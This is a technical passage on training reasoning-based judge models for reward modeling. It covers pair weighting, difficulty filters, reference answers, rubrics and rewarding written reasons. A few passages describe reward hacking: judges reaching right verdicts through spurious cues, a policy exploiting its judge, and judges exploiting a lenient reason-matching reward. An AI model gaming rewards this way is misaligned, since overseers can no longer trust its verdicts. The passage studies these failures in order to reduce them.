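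- Each pair's weight is $p^-/(p^+ + p^-)$, the probability that the judge gives to the rejected response. Scores of 0.9 and 0.1 give a weight of 0.1, and scores of 0.3 and 0.6 give 0.67.
- Each critique's weight is its share of the total score for that response. If four critiques of the chosen response lead to scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, their weights are 0.375, 0.292, 0.208 and 0.125. Training makes critiques above the average of 0.25 more likely. For the rejected response, it discourages the critiques that led to high scores.

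This objective suits contested pairs. If 60% of votes favor the firm email, the opposing training updates balance when the judge gives that email a probability of 60%. GRPO with a single verdict instead favors picking the firm email every time.

Feng and colleagues compared the method with others on three test sets. For Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy was:

| Training | Helpfulness and harmlessness | Instruction following | Math |
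|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward model | 67.4% | 63.4% | 80.4% |
| Pairwise judge, GRPO | 65.3% | 53.4% | 50.2% |
| Dual-weighted judge | 72.2% | 65.2% | 84.2% |

The GRPO judge does no better than guessing on math, although Su and colleagues obtained large gains on math pairs with GRPO. It may have done poorly because it lacked initial fine-tuning or made formatting errors. The method's lead of 1.8 to 4.8 points over the scalar model is therefore more informative than its lead over GRPO. The pair weight clearly matters to the method, since removing it from a 3-billion-parameter version lowered math accuracy from 81.6% to 62.1%.

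The same weight makes wrong labels more harmful. If the judge scores the better response 0.9 and the worse one 0.1, the pair gets a weight of 0.1 when its label is correct and 0.9 when it is wrong. Feng and colleagues don't test the method with noisy labels. A builder who uses it has more reason than usual to remove wrong labels first.

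## Choosing pairs by difficulty

A judge learns nothing from a correctly labeled pair that it already gets right every time. GRPO compares each rollout only with the others in its group, so when all of them earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the rollouts use compute without providing a training signal. Many developers therefore estimate how often a model judges each pair correctly and train only on pairs for which that rate falls within a chosen range.

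### Groups without a signal

If the judge's pass rate on a pair is $q$, all $G$ rollouts in a group reach the same verdict with probability

$$q^G + (1-q)^G.$$

Groups that contain both verdicts also differ in how hard they push the judge. When $k$ of the $G$ rollouts match the label, the advantages of those $k$ rollouts add up to $\sqrt{k(G-k)}$. In a group of 8, the sum is 4 for an even split, 2.65 for seven right and one wrong, and 0 for eight right. The last column averages this sum over many groups:

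| Pass rate | No signal, groups of 4 | No signal, groups of 8 | Average sum, groups of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5% | 0.8% | 3.7 |
| 70% | 24.8% | 5.8% | 3.3 |
| 90% | 65.6% | 43.0% | 1.7 |
| 99% | 96.1% | 92.3% | 0.2 |

In groups of 8, a pair with a 90% pass rate still trains the judge almost half as strongly as an evenly split pair does. At 99%, nearly all the compute is wasted. Smaller groups waste a larger share of it, and Liu and colleagues at DeepSeek used groups of 4 to save compute.

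These figures assume a reward of 1 or 0. For RIGHTDIFF, Chen and colleagues multiply the reward for the verdict by a score for citing the right evidence, so eight correct rollouts usually earn different rewards and an easy pair still changes the judge. Eight wrong rollouts still all earn zero. *Think-J* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) adds a term to the reward for how well the judge predicts the strength of the preference. With a small weight, this term raised a 32-billion-parameter judge's score on RewardBench from 89.5% to 90.5% but lowered a 7-billion-parameter judge's from 85.3% to 84.5%. With a larger weight, the 32-billion-parameter judge fell to 74.8% and the 7-billion-parameter judge to 78.3%. A graded reward can therefore make easy pairs useful for training, but it also trains the judge on something besides the verdict.

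### What common filters keep

Liu and colleagues had a small model, DeepSeek-V2-Lite-Chat, judge each pair three times, and they dropped the pairs that it got right all three times. Huang and colleagues used the same three-try rule to choose pairs for Think-J's initial fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues had their fine-tuned judge try each pair 8 times, kept the pairs it got right 2 to 6 times, and sampled 5,000 of those for GRPO. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* uses the same range and also trains on 5,000 pairs. The share of pairs that each rule keeps depends on the pass rate of the model doing the judging:

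| Pass rate | Kept by the three-try rule | Kept by the 2-to-6 rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.9% | 18.7% |
| 50% | 87.5% | 93.0% |
| 75% | 57.8% | 63.3% |
| 90% | 27.1% | 18.7% |
| 99% | 3.0% | 0.3% |

The rules differ most on pairs with a very low pass rate. A judge that guesses at random is right half the time, so a pass rate of 10% means that the judge consistently prefers the response labeled worse. Either the judge is making a mistake that training could correct, or the label is wrong, and wrong labels are more common among hard pairs. The three-try rule keeps nearly all of these pairs, while the 2-to-6 rule drops four fifths of them.

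Neither rule separates easy pairs from hard ones cleanly, because a few tries give only a rough estimate of the judge's accuracy on a pair. In a pool where the judge is right 95% of the time on four fifths of the pairs and 50% of the time on the rest, 53% of groups of 8 would have no signal without a filter. The three-try rule lowers that to 27%, and the 2-to-6 rule to 14%. Some easy pairs pass either filter because the judge happened to make mistakes on them, and they turn out easy again in training.

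Better estimates also take more compute. Chen and colleagues started with about 109,000 pairs and used 50,000 for fine-tuning, which left up to 59,000 to test. Judging each of those eight times would take up to 472,000 judgments, while one training pass over the 5,000 selected pairs needs 40,000. Sampling a judgment takes less compute than training on it, and a builder can reuse the estimates in later runs that start from the same judge. But in a single short run, finding the informative pairs can take more compute than it saves.

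How much a filter removes depends on the source of the pairs. For Think-J, Huang and colleagues began with 10,000 pairs from Skywork-80K, and the three-try rule left 1,496. A pool in which every pair had a pass rate of 95% would shrink by about as much. Merging similar prompts then reduced the Think-J set to 870 pairs, and a label check reduced it to 707. DeepSeek-R1 wrote a judgment for each remaining pair, and the judge learned to imitate these judgments before reinforcement learning began.

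Other builders balance difficulty levels instead of only removing easy pairs. *FairJudge* (2026) draws 7,900 pairs from a pool of 100,000 in roughly even numbers across topics, difficulty levels and winning positions. Hard pairs rise from 6.1% of the data to 16.8%, and the share of ties also grows. Balancing the sample helps preserve topics that the judge already handles well, which strict filters can remove almost entirely.

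### When a middling pass rate is a coin toss

A model that solves the divisor problem half the time has usually worked out the answer in those attempts, because it is unlikely to guess 24, but a judge choosing between two responses can be right half the time by guessing. If the judge finds the decisive difference between the responses in a share $s$ of its rollouts and guesses in the others, its pass rate is $(1+s)/2$. A pass rate of 50% then corresponds to $s = 0$, 75% to $s = 0.5$ and 90% to $s = 0.8$. A rule centered on 50%, which would select half-solved problems in mathematics, therefore favors pairs on which the judge only guesses. The 2-to-6 rule keeps 93% of those pairs and only 63% of the pairs on which the judge finds the difference half the time.

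Some pairs with pass rates near 50% are excellent training data. Suppose the judge notices an error in one rollout out of ten and guesses in the other nine, for a pass rate of 55%. In a large group, the rollouts where it notices the error get an advantage of +0.90, and those where it guesses average −0.10, so training makes noticing more common. A pair of equally good emails to the landlord has about the same pass rate, but the judge has no difference in quality to notice, so the advantages reinforce whichever arguments happened to come before the answer marked correct.

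A builder needs some other measurement to tell them apart. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) distinguishes how stable a judge's repeated verdicts are from how often it agrees with other judges. It also compares how often the verdicts flip with the gap between the scores the judge gives each response separately. Split verdicts on responses with nearly equal scores suggest a close call, although a judge that overlooks an error would also score the two responses alike. A stronger model provides a better check, because if it gets the pair right in all of 8 tries, there is probably a real difference to find. One try isn't enough, because a guess would match the label half the time. Chen and colleagues kept only pairs on which a much larger model agreed with the label, but if that model was guessing on the equally good emails, half of those pairs would have passed.

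Position bias distorts the pass rate in a different way. Suppose a judge always picks the first response on a certain pair. If the response labeled better comes first in all 8 tries, the judge scores 8 of 8 and the pair looks too easy. If it comes second in all 8, the judge scores 0 and the pair looks too hard. If the order is shuffled for every try, the judge scores about 4 of 8 and the pair's difficulty looks ideal.

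Requiring the judge to be right in both orders helps with both problems. A coin toss is right in both orders only a quarter of the time, and a judge that always picks the first response never is. If verdicts in the two orders are independent, the pass rate falls from $q$ to $q^2$. Applying the 2-to-6 rule to 8 such double verdicts changes which pairs survive:

| How the judge decides | Pass rate, one order | Kept, one order | Pass rate, both orders | Kept, both orders |
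|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always guesses | 50% | 93% | 25% | 63% |
| Finds the difference half the time | 75% | 63% | 56% | 91% |
| Finds the difference 80% of the time | 90% | 19% | 81% | 47% |
| Always picks the first response | 0% or 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The rule now keeps a larger share of the half-understood pairs than of the coin tosses, but it needs twice as many judgments and still keeps most of the coin tosses. A builder could instead raise the lower limit and keep pairs with 3 to 7 correct double verdicts out of 8, which would retain 32% of the coin tosses and 91% of the half-understood pairs.

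If the training reward also requires the judge to be right in both orders, the chance that all 8 attempts in a group earn the same reward drops from 43% to 19% for a pair with a 90% pass rate, so easy pairs stay useful for longer. For a pair the judge gets right half the time, that chance rises from 0.8% to 10%.

*The Art of Interrogation* (2026) describes a similar problem in spatial reasoning, where a model earns reward for consistent answers to related questions. When the training code pairs answers at random, a model that guesses gets half the full reward on average, however many answers it gives. Under a stricter pairing rule, its average reward shrinks toward zero as the groups of answers grow. Judges can also choose among more than two responses. With four, a guess is right a quarter of the time, so a 50% pass rate already shows some understanding. DeepSeek-GRM's rule also makes guessing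 less successful, though by a smaller amount, because it counts tied scores as wrong. If a tenth of the scores are ties, guessing is right 45% of the time.

### Whose pass rate, and when

Measuring difficulty with a small model takes the least compute, but the small model used here, DeepSeek-V2-Lite-Chat, differs from the main DeepSeek-GRM judge. It has 16 billion parameters, only some of which are active for each word, while the judge has 27 billion and comes from a different family, Gemma 2. Pairs that the small model always gets right are probably easy for the judge too, so the filter probably removes few useful pairs. But pairs that the small model sometimes gets wrong may also be easy for the judge, so the filter leaves many groups without a training signal.

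Using the judge that is about to be trained avoids this mismatch. The estimate of difficulty is also fairer if the judge hasn't seen the pairs before. Chen and colleagues tested their judge only on pairs left out of its fine-tuning. Its pass rate would have been too high on pairs it had already learned to judge.

A difficulty measurement made before training goes out of date as the judge improves. A pair with a 70% pass rate gives no signal in 6% of groups of 8. If training raises the pass rate to 95%, that share rises to 66%. Pass rates change fastest on pairs that are repeated during training. RIGHTDIFF trained for 200 steps on 5,000 pairs, so with more than 25 pairs per step, some would have been repeated. The change seems to be slower on unseen pairs. The 8-billion-parameter judge's accuracy on RewardBench rose only from 84.2% to 86.1% over the 200 steps, and a gain that small doesn't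 require a new difficulty estimate for every pair.

Developers can also filter during training, using the current judge's own rollouts. Xu and colleagues trained TIR-Judge with DAPO, a variant of GRPO whose dynamic sampling discards any group in which all the verdicts are right or all are wrong. The estimate of difficulty is always current because it comes from the same 8 rollouts that would supply the update. The developer has to generate more groups to replace the discarded ones, for a total of about 1.8 groups per useful one at a pass rate of 90% and 13 at 99%.

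Dynamic sampling gives every batch the same number of useful groups, which makes the updates larger and steadier, but a builder could get much of this benefit by using larger batches. It doesn't change which verdicts training reinforces, because the groups it discards have no signal and would contribute only the drift penalty to the update. It also doesn't remove coin tosses. In the pool described above, pairs with a 50% pass rate are a fifth of the data but 42% of the groups that dynamic sampling keeps.

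TIR-Judge's version may also discard some useful groups. A rollout with the right verdict gets the full reward only if its format is valid and its code runs without errors. Otherwise it gets a tenth of that reward. Eight correct rollouts can therefore have different rewards, from which the judge can learn to write better code. But the rule, as Xu and colleagues state it, drops any group whose verdicts are all right, even if the rewards differ.

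*Efficient Agentic Reasoning Through Self-Regulated Simulative Planning* (2026), which trains models that act as agents, filters the data before training to avoid generating extra groups, then filters the unused data again with intermediate versions of the model. For questions that require expensive web searches, it measures difficulty by having another model answer from memory. Periodic filtering would suit judges too, since their pass rates probably change slowly enough to be remeasured only once per epoch.

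### Filtered against unfiltered pairs

No published work seems to compare a judge trained by GRPO on pairs selected by difficulty with the same judge trained on an equal number of random pairs. RIGHTDIFF's main ablation changes the reward, not the choice of pairs. In DeepSeek-GRM's ablation, accuracy falls from 69.9% to 68.7% without "rejective sampling", but this setting removes the judgments used for fine-tuning before reinforcement learning, so it doesn't test the effect of removing easy pairs from the GRPO data.

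The nearest equal-size comparison concerns Think-J's initial fine-tuning. Huang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 1,000 written judgments, chosen in different ways, and measured its accuracy on RewardBench:

| 1,000 examples | Chat | Safety | Reasoning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 64.8% | 76.5% | 63.4% | 68.8% |
| Chatbot Arena, random | 66.0% | 74.3% | 64.4% | 68.3% |
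| Skywork, random | 75.1% | 82.0% | 66.4% | 75.4% |
| Skywork, longest judgments | 77.2% | 79.3% | 61.8% | 74.2% |
| Skywork, pairs that Llama 3 failed | 76.4% | 85.0% | 66.5% | 76.1% |

Choosing pairs that the model failed added 0.7 points over choosing at random, which is well within the normal variation between runs. Changing the source of the pairs made a difference of 7 points. Choosing the pairs with the longest judgments did slightly worse than choosing at random, so length is a poor proxy for difficulty. Huang and colleagues attribute this result to a surplus of math and code among those pairs.

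Huang and colleagues also split HH-RLHF into four groups by the gap between an external reward model's scores for the two responses, and trained on each group separately. A scalar reward model's accuracy dropped sharply, even below chance, when it was trained on the two groups rated lower in quality, while Think-J's accuracy stayed relatively stable. That suggests reasoning judges tolerate difficult or doubtful pairs better than scalar models. But the training data always included the 707 selected pairs, and the good start these gave Think-J may explain some of its stability.

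Studies of other kinds of training disagree on whether selecting data by difficulty helps. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) measures difficulty by how weakly a DPO-trained model prefers the chosen response. Training on the hardest 10% of pairs matched training on the full dataset and beat five other selection methods at the same size. *Rethinking Data Selection* (2026) compares five difficulty scores with random sampling for supervised fine-tuning and finds random sampling consistently competitive and often best. Accuracy usually leveled off with half the data or less, whichever method chose it. When a dataset is that repetitive, a small sample can match the whole without being well chosen, so the first paper's comparison with other methods at equal size is better evidence about difficulty than its comparison with the full dataset.

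For models that solve math problems with GRPO, *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports gains from keeping only problems that the model currently solves, for example, 25% to 75% of the time. Average accuracy on five benchmarks rose by 4.2 points for a 3-billion-parameter model and 4.5 for a 7-billion-parameter one, and the filtered runs overtook plain GRPO with fewer than half as many updates. Pass rate is a better measure of difficulty for math problems than for pairs, because a judge can choose the right response in a pair 50% of the time by guessing.

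*Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) gives a reason to expect less from choosing pairs by difficulty when training judges. It tests a filter that favors prompts with a predicted pass rate close to 50%. In all twelve settings, the filter increased the share of groups with mixed results, which provide a training signal, by 8 to 19 points, but this alone was not enough to improve accuracy. In the five settings where the prompts' average predicted pass rate was below 50%, the filter favored easier prompts, and accuracy improved significantly in four. In the seven settings where the average was above 50%, it favored harder prompts, and accuracy did not improve significantly in any.

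A judge will nearly always be in the second situation, because guessing alone gives it 50% accuracy. Xu and colleagues measured an untrained Qwen3 8B judge at 87.0% on RewardBench and 77.9% on RM-Bench. If the same pattern holds for judges, selecting pairs with pass rates near 50% will increase the updates during training without making the judge more accurate. A lighter filter is easier to defend. It would drop only the pairs that the starting judge gets right in every try and in both orders, then sample at random from the rest, so that pairs with pass rates of 70% to 90% stay in the training set.

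## Reference answers, rubrics and written reasons in the training data

Every pair so far has consisted of a prompt, two responses and a label. A builder can also attach something that explains the label or makes it easier to reach. For the divisor problem, whose answer is 24, and the email asking a landlord to fix the heating, the additions might be:

| Addition | Example | Will the judge have it in use? |
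|---|---|---|
| Reference answer | "24" | Only if someone already knows the answer |
| Rubric | "Asks for the repair, says how long the heating has been off, stays polite" | Only if someone writes one for each new prompt, or the judge writes its own |
| Written reason | "Response B asks to install a heater, which won't get the heating fixed" | No, because it concerns these two responses |
| Label as a hint | "Response A is better" | No |

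A judge that is given a reference answer, rubric or written reasons in every training prompt gets little practice at judging without them. If this material won't be available after training, the builder can keep it out of the judge's prompt and use it only to compute the reward or to prepare text for the judge to imitate.

### Reference answers turn judging into matching

Liu and colleagues at DeepSeek tested how much references help a finished judge. They showed the 27-billion-parameter DeepSeek-GRM the known answer beside the responses in PPE Correctness, and its accuracy rose from 59.8% to 91.6%. Combining the scores from 32 judgments without a reference raised it only to 60.4%. The gain varied by subject:

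| Part of PPE Correctness | No reference | With reference |
|---|---|---|
| General exam questions | 64.8% | 98.2% |
| Competition math | 68.8% | 97.5% |
| Graduate-level science | 55.6% | 99.8% |
| Programming tasks | 50.1% | 86.6% |
| Checkable instructions | 59.8% | 75.9% |

With a reference answer, graduate-level science went from one of the hardest parts for the judge to the easiest. Its questions are multiple choice, so a judge with the answer only has to compare letters. The known answer also determined the label, so showing it to the judge nearly reveals the label. Even with a reference, the judge was less accurate on code, where two correct programs can look very different, and least accurate on instructions such as "use exactly three bullet points", which many different responses can satisfy.

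These figures show how a reference affects a judge in use. If the training prompts also included references, the judge would have little left to learn from those pairs. If its pass rate on every math pair were 97.5%, all 8 rollouts would agree in 82% of groups, compared with 5% at a pass rate of 68.8%. The remaining groups would mostly reward careful comparison of final answers. Training would never require this judge to solve a problem itself, as it would have to do without a reference.

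Training a judge with reference answers makes sense when it will also have them after training. The judge can learn to accept correct answers that a simple matcher rejects because of their form. For this, its training pairs should include many correct answers in unusual forms and wrong answers that look close to the reference.

The judge also inherits the reference's faults. If the stored answer to the divisor problem is 23 instead of the correct 24, a judge that has learned to match solutions to the reference will pick the wrong one, even if it could have worked out the right answer itself. The landlord email has many good answers, so a firm reference email may lead the judge to mark down a friendly one that would work just as well.

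A builder could teach the judge to question the reference by sometimes supplying a wrong one that matches the rejected response. If a share $c$ of the references are wrong in this way, a judge that always follows the reference is right $1-c$ of the time. A judge that ignores it, solves a share $s$ of the problems and guesses on the rest is right $(1+s)/2$ of the time. Solving the problem therefore pays better than following the reference when

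$$c > \frac{1-s}{2}.$$

For a judge that solves 80% of the problems, more than 10% of the references would have to be wrong. A judge that can both solve the problem and use the reference would do best by using its own solution when its confidence is high and the reference when its confidence is low.

The judge can also write its own reference, as J1 often did. Chen and colleagues' prompt for RM-R1 requires this for math, code and other reasoning tasks. The judge solves the problem first, then compares both responses with its solution. It therefore works the same way in training and in use, but the reference is only as good as the judge's own answer.

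### Rubrics from the judge and rubrics from the data

A rubric reveals less than a reference answer because it lists the qualities that matter, but the judge must still work out which response has them. The easiest way to get a rubric is to have the judge write it, but an early experiment by Liu and colleagues suggested that this helps little without training.

They had GPT-4o write criteria for each test pair, which they call principles, and then score the responses. They did this four times per pair and kept the principles that led to the right verdict. They then compared the filtered principles with those that each model wrote for itself:

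| Judge | Principles | Difficult chat | Checkable instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | None | 76.1% | 56.0% |
| GPT-4o | Its own | 75.9% | 55.6% |
| GPT-4o | Filtered | 77.8% | 57.5% |
| GPT-4o | Written by DeepSeek-GRM | 78.1% | 58.3% |
| Gemma 2 27B | None | 59.1% | 56.1% |
| Gemma 2 27B | Its own | 64.0% | 55.8% |
| Gemma 2 27B | Filtered | 68.0% | 57.3% |

GPT-4o gained nothing from its own principles, although Gemma gained 4.9 points on difficult chat. The filtered principles did better, but some of their gain comes from label leakage, because the filter used the same labels that later measured accuracy. For example, GPT-4o might value brevity in one attempt and thoroughness in another, and pick a different winner each time. If the filter keeps only the principle that picked the labeled winner, that principle gives the next judge information about the label.

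The principles from DeepSeek-GRM, the trained judge, are better evidence because it wrote them without seeing the labels. GPT-4o did at least as well with them as with the filtered ones. But DeepSeek-GRM had already read both responses, so its principles may have contained its opinion of them as well as general advice about what to look for. Writing principles also seems to help DeepSeek-GRM itself. When Liu and colleagues removed that step, its average over four benchmarks fell from 69.9% to 67.5%.

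RM-R1 writes a rubric for chat prompts, with a weight for each criterion and a justification of the weights. Chen and colleagues added the parts of their method one at a time to a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and measured accuracy on RewardBench:

| Training | Difficult chat | Safety | Reasoning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.3% | 86.8% | 86.3% | 85.8% |
| Reinforcement learning | 81.5% | 89.7% | 94.4% | 89.5% |
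| Adding rubrics | 82.5% | 90.8% | 94.2% | 90.1% |
| Adding task categories | 82.6% | 91.6% | 96.3% | 90.8% |
| Imitating written judgments first | 83.1% | 91.9% | 95.2% | 91.4% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning alone is insufficient, but it accounted for 3.7 of the 5.6 points gained. Rubrics added 0.6, which is about the standard error of a score on this benchmark. The judge uses the task categories to decide whether to write a rubric or solve the problem, and adding them helped most on reasoning, by 2.1 points. This supports having the judge solve problems more than it supports having it write rubrics.

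The imitation stage may matter more for what the rubrics contain. In the sickle-cell example, the judge trained only by reinforcement learning gave medical accuracy no weight. The full RM-R1 judge gave it 40% and identified some symptoms in one response as not typical of the disease. It had learned to write rubrics by imitating stronger models' judgments, though a single example can't show how often this helps.

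A builder can instead supply a rubric with each pair, but a judge trained to read rubrics will need one for every new prompt. Rubric-ARM, which *EnGRICH* describes, therefore trains a second model to write rubrics alongside the judge and rewards that model based on whether the judge's verdict is right. Both models must run whenever someone uses the judge.

*Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* describes a way to use supplied rubrics without making the judge depend on them:

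1. The judge writes its own criteria and verdict without seeing the reference rubric.
2. The training code puts the rubric into the prompt and computes how likely the same judge would have been to write each word.
3. Words that the rubric makes more likely get a large weight, and words that it makes less likely get a small one.
4. Training raises the probability of the heavily weighted words when the rubric is absent.

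Suppose the judge is writing a criterion about how long the heating has been off. A word gets a weight of 0.97 if seeing the rubric doubles its probability, and 0.03 if seeing the rubric halves it. The judge therefore moves toward what it would have written if it had seen the rubric.

On HelpSteer3 pairs, removing this step lowered the judge's accuracy on individual criteria from 65.8% to 63.4% and its overall accuracy from 76.7% to 76.2%. Removing the separate reward for verdicts on each criterion lowered accuracy on individual criteria much further, to 56.5%. A good rubric helps the judge decide what to examine, but the judge also needs training in applying each criterion correctly.

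The usual check on a supplied rubric is whether a model that follows it reaches the labeled verdict. This check is weak because "Has a subject line" would pass as the main criterion for the landlord emails if the better email happened to have one and the other didn't. A stricter check would apply the rubric to other responses to the same prompt, because a rubric that works only on its own pair may have been written to fit the label. UltraFeedback has four responses per prompt, so a builder could write the rubric from one pair and test it on the other two responses.

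### Showing a model the label

Liu and colleagues prepared written judgments for DeepSeek-GRM to imitate. For each pair of responses, they sampled three judgments from a model without giving it the label, and could add a fourth with the label in the prompt, which they call hinted sampling. The hint gave them examples for pairs that the model kept getting wrong. For HelpSteer2 pairs, it included how strongly annotators preferred the preferred response.

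The label sometimes led the model to skip the reasoning, probably because a model given the answer can just score the favored response higher. A filter that keeps only judgments matching the label can't detect this. Suppose 40% of the judgments a model writes without the label rest on sound reasoning that always reaches the right verdict, and the rest are guesses. The filter keeps every sound judgment and half of the guesses, so 57% of the kept judgments are sound. When the label is in the prompt, nearly all judgments match it, so the filter keeps the unsound ones too and the share stays at 40% or lower. A judge trained on these judgments won't have the label in its prompt, so it may learn to give verdicts that its written reasoning doesn't support.

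Hinted judgments still helped. After the imitation stage, the judge averaged 68.8% on four benchmarks with both kinds of judgment, 68.0% without the hinted ones, 67.4% without the unhinted ones and 66.1% without either. Removing one kind also changed the amount of training text, so the gap between 68.0% and 67.4% is weak evidence that unhinted judgments are better.

Chen and colleagues gave strong models such as o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet the label and asked them to justify it. They trained one judge on these justifications and another to output only the verdict, using the same set of about 9,000 pairs. The judge trained on justifications scored 72.0% on RMB, against 66.9% for the other, but the gaps on RM-Bench (76.3% against 74.8%) and RewardBench (89.0% against 88.8%) were small. Reasons written with the label in view can evidently be useful when the model that writes them can find the real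 difference between the responses. When the model can't judge a pair, it is safer to leave that pair out of the imitation data and train the judge on it with reinforcement learning instead.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

A judge may reach the right verdict by guessing or by following a cue. Researchers can check its argument against the reasons annotators wrote in HelpSteer3. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro compare judges' critiques with these reasons. The critique was flawed in 26.1% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's own correct verdicts, 33.6% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 44.2% of those from the 7-billion-parameter RM-R1 judge that started from an R1-distilled model.

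Lai, Huang and colleagues, in *R-Align*, measure nearly the same thing under the name spurious correctness:

$$\text{spurious correctness} = \frac{\text{right verdicts with reasoning that doesn't fit the reference}}{\text{all right verdicts}}.$$

Gemini 3 Pro prepared the reference reasons. For HelpSteer3, it merged the annotators' comments into one explanation. RewardBench 2 and PPE Preference have labels but no reasons, so it was given each label and wrote an explanation for it. Gemini 3 Pro then picked out the decisive points in each reference and checked whether the judge had identified them. In one example, someone is upset about a failed presentation. The judge prefers the right response, but only because it has bullet points, while the reference explanation is that the response is empathetic.

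Rewarding the verdict alone made this worse for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge, while rewarding its reasoning as well made it better:

| Training | HelpSteer3: accuracy | HelpSteer3: spurious | RewardBench 2: spurious | PPE Preference: spurious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.1% | 40.0% | 20.1% | 36.9% |
| Verdict only | 75.5% | 46.9% | 29.0% | 45.7% |
| R-Align | 76.3% | 29.2% | 14.6% | 26.9% |

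The harm from verdict-only training was less clear at 8 billion parameters, where spurious correctness fell from 45.8% to 44.6% on HelpSteer3 and rose by one or two points on the other two. R-Align lowered spurious correctness on all three.

The absolute rates are unreliable. Lai and colleagues report a rate of 12.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro on HelpSteer3, less than half the rate Wang and colleagues report. Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest rates of any model, from 1.6% to 5.6%, but it also wrote the references and graded the answers. A good reason counts against a judge if the reference leaves it out. On PPE Preference, the voters' reasons are unknown, so the reference is Gemini's guess, and voters may have had several different reasons when a pair was contested.

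Spurious correctness rates may still help predict how well a judge works for training, even when accuracy doesn't. Lai and colleagues trained a Qwen3 8B policy with each of two judges, the 32-billion-parameter Reward Reasoning Model and an ordinary Qwen3 14B. The judges were about equally accurate on HelpSteer3, at 74.7% and 74.1%, but their spurious correctness was 59.0% and 40.0%. The policy trained with the Reward Reasoning Model collapsed on later tests, while the one trained with Qwen3 14B kept improving. The judges also differ in size and training, so the comparison can't establish the cause, but the result fits the idea that a policy exploits whatever the judge responds to.

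### Rewarding the reasons as well as the verdict

A builder can train the judge to imitate human reasons or use human reasons to score the ones the judge writes. Wang and colleagues first tested several scoring methods on 49 critiques whose correctness they had labeled. GPT-5 mini was right on 24 of them when it assessed each critique directly, and on 42 when it extracted the main points from both the critique and the human reason and compared them. The human reasons helped, although the sample is small.

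The resulting method, RM-NLHF, gives a judgment no reward for a wrong verdict, a reward of 1 for a right one, and a bonus $\lambda$ if its main points match the annotator's with an F1 score above 0.5. This score combines the share of the judge's points that the annotator also made with the share of the annotator's points that the judge also made. Suppose the annotator wrote that Response B never asks for the repair and is too long. A judge that mentions only the missing request scores 0.67 and gets the bonus. If it also says that Response B is less polite, its score drops to 0.5 and it loses the bonus. The rule discourages padding, but it also penalizes true observations that the annotator left out. Scoring only the share of the annotator's points that the judge made would avoid this penalty, but Wang and colleagues found that judges tended to exploit that version.

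The bonus can have a large effect under GRPO even when its weight $\lambda$ is small, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which shrinks with $\lambda$. If all 8 verdicts on a pair are right and 4 of the judgments earn the bonus, those 4 get an advantage of +1 and the others get −1, however small $\lambda$ is. An easy pair that would otherwise give no training signal then trains the judge only on its reasons. On HelpSteer3, judges trained with the bonus did better than judges rewarded only for verdicts from about step 70 onward.

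Most datasets have no written reasons. For pairs without them, Wang and colleagues train a scalar model, MetaRM, to predict the reward from the prompt, the responses and the judge's critique. They train MetaRM on pairs with human reasons and keep updating it during the judge's training because the judge's critiques change.

*EnGRICH* builds on the same data. Its 60,000 training pairs include 12,000 from HelpSteer3 with human reasons and 48,000 with labels only, from Skywork-80K, HH-RLHF and sources for math, code, instructions and creative writing. Qwen3.7-Max turns each human reason into a short list of specific claims about the two responses, such as "Response B never asks for the repair". A small model learns to write such lists from the prompt and responses alone, and a second one checks whether the judge's critique states each claim correctly, omits it or gets it wrong. With $m$ correct,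 $u$ missing and $e$ wrong, the score is

$$\frac{2m}{2m+u+2e}.$$

Two correct claims, one missing claim and one wrong claim give a score of 4/7 ≈ 0.57. A wrong claim lowers the score more than a missing one. The reward for a correct verdict is 1 plus a multiple of this score. Neither helper model is needed after training.

Average accuracy on seven benchmarks was:

| Training | Qwen3 4B | Gemma 3 12B |
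|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 63.1% |
| Imitating the human reasons | 61.4% | 65.2% |
| GRPO, verdict only | 65.9% | 67.4% |
| RM-NLHF | 66.3% | 67.2% |
| EnGRICH | 69.2% | 70.3% |

Training the judge to imitate the reasons worked worst, and it left the smaller judge worse than no training. RM-NLHF did no better overall than rewarding the verdict alone, so its advantage on HelpSteer3 seems not to have carried over to these broader tests. EnGRICH added about 3 points for both models. Another test of EnGRICH used the same 60,000 labelled pairs throughout but varied the number with reasons (0, 3,000, 6,000 or 12,000), and accuracy rose with that number.

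The gain depended on extending the method to pairs without written reasons. When the researchers scored the Gemma judge's reasoning only on the 12,000 HelpSteer3 pairs, its average fell to 67.4%, the same as with verdict rewards alone. When they froze the claim-writing model before reinforcement learning began, the average was 66.7%. Normally, that model keeps learning during reinforcement learning, including from the 48,000 other pairs, where it gets a higher reward if its claims lead to higher scores for critiques with right verdicts than for those with wrong ones. The human reasons therefore helped the model start, but much of what it learned afterward came from labels without reasons.

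One part of EnGRICH could make wrong labels more harmful. If all 8 rollouts disagree with the label, ordinary GRPO learns nothing from the pair. EnGRICH instead shows the judge one of its critiques with the list of claims and asks for a revision, withholding the label so that the judge won't just switch its verdict to match. If the revision reaches the labeled verdict, it replaces the original rollout and becomes the only one in the group with a positive advantage. This helps when the judge missed a real error, but wrong labels are also most common among pairs on which every rollout disagrees with the label. If the label is wrong, training on such a revision would reinforce an argument for the worse response.

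The 48,000 pairs include 9,000 from Magpie, which ArmoRM labeled, and 4,000 from HH-RLHF, so some labels are probably wrong. Removing the revisions lowered the Gemma judge's average by only 1 point, and more than half of that loss came from RewardBench 2. A builder who keeps the revision step could limit it to pairs with checked answers or pairs where a stronger model agrees with the label.

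## Mixing chat, math, code and safety data

Developers usually want one judge for every kind of prompt, so they train it on a mixture of domains. Published mixes for reinforcement learning differ widely:

| Judge | Pairs | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| J1 | About 22,000 | 17,000 from WildChat with altered requests; 5,000 math |
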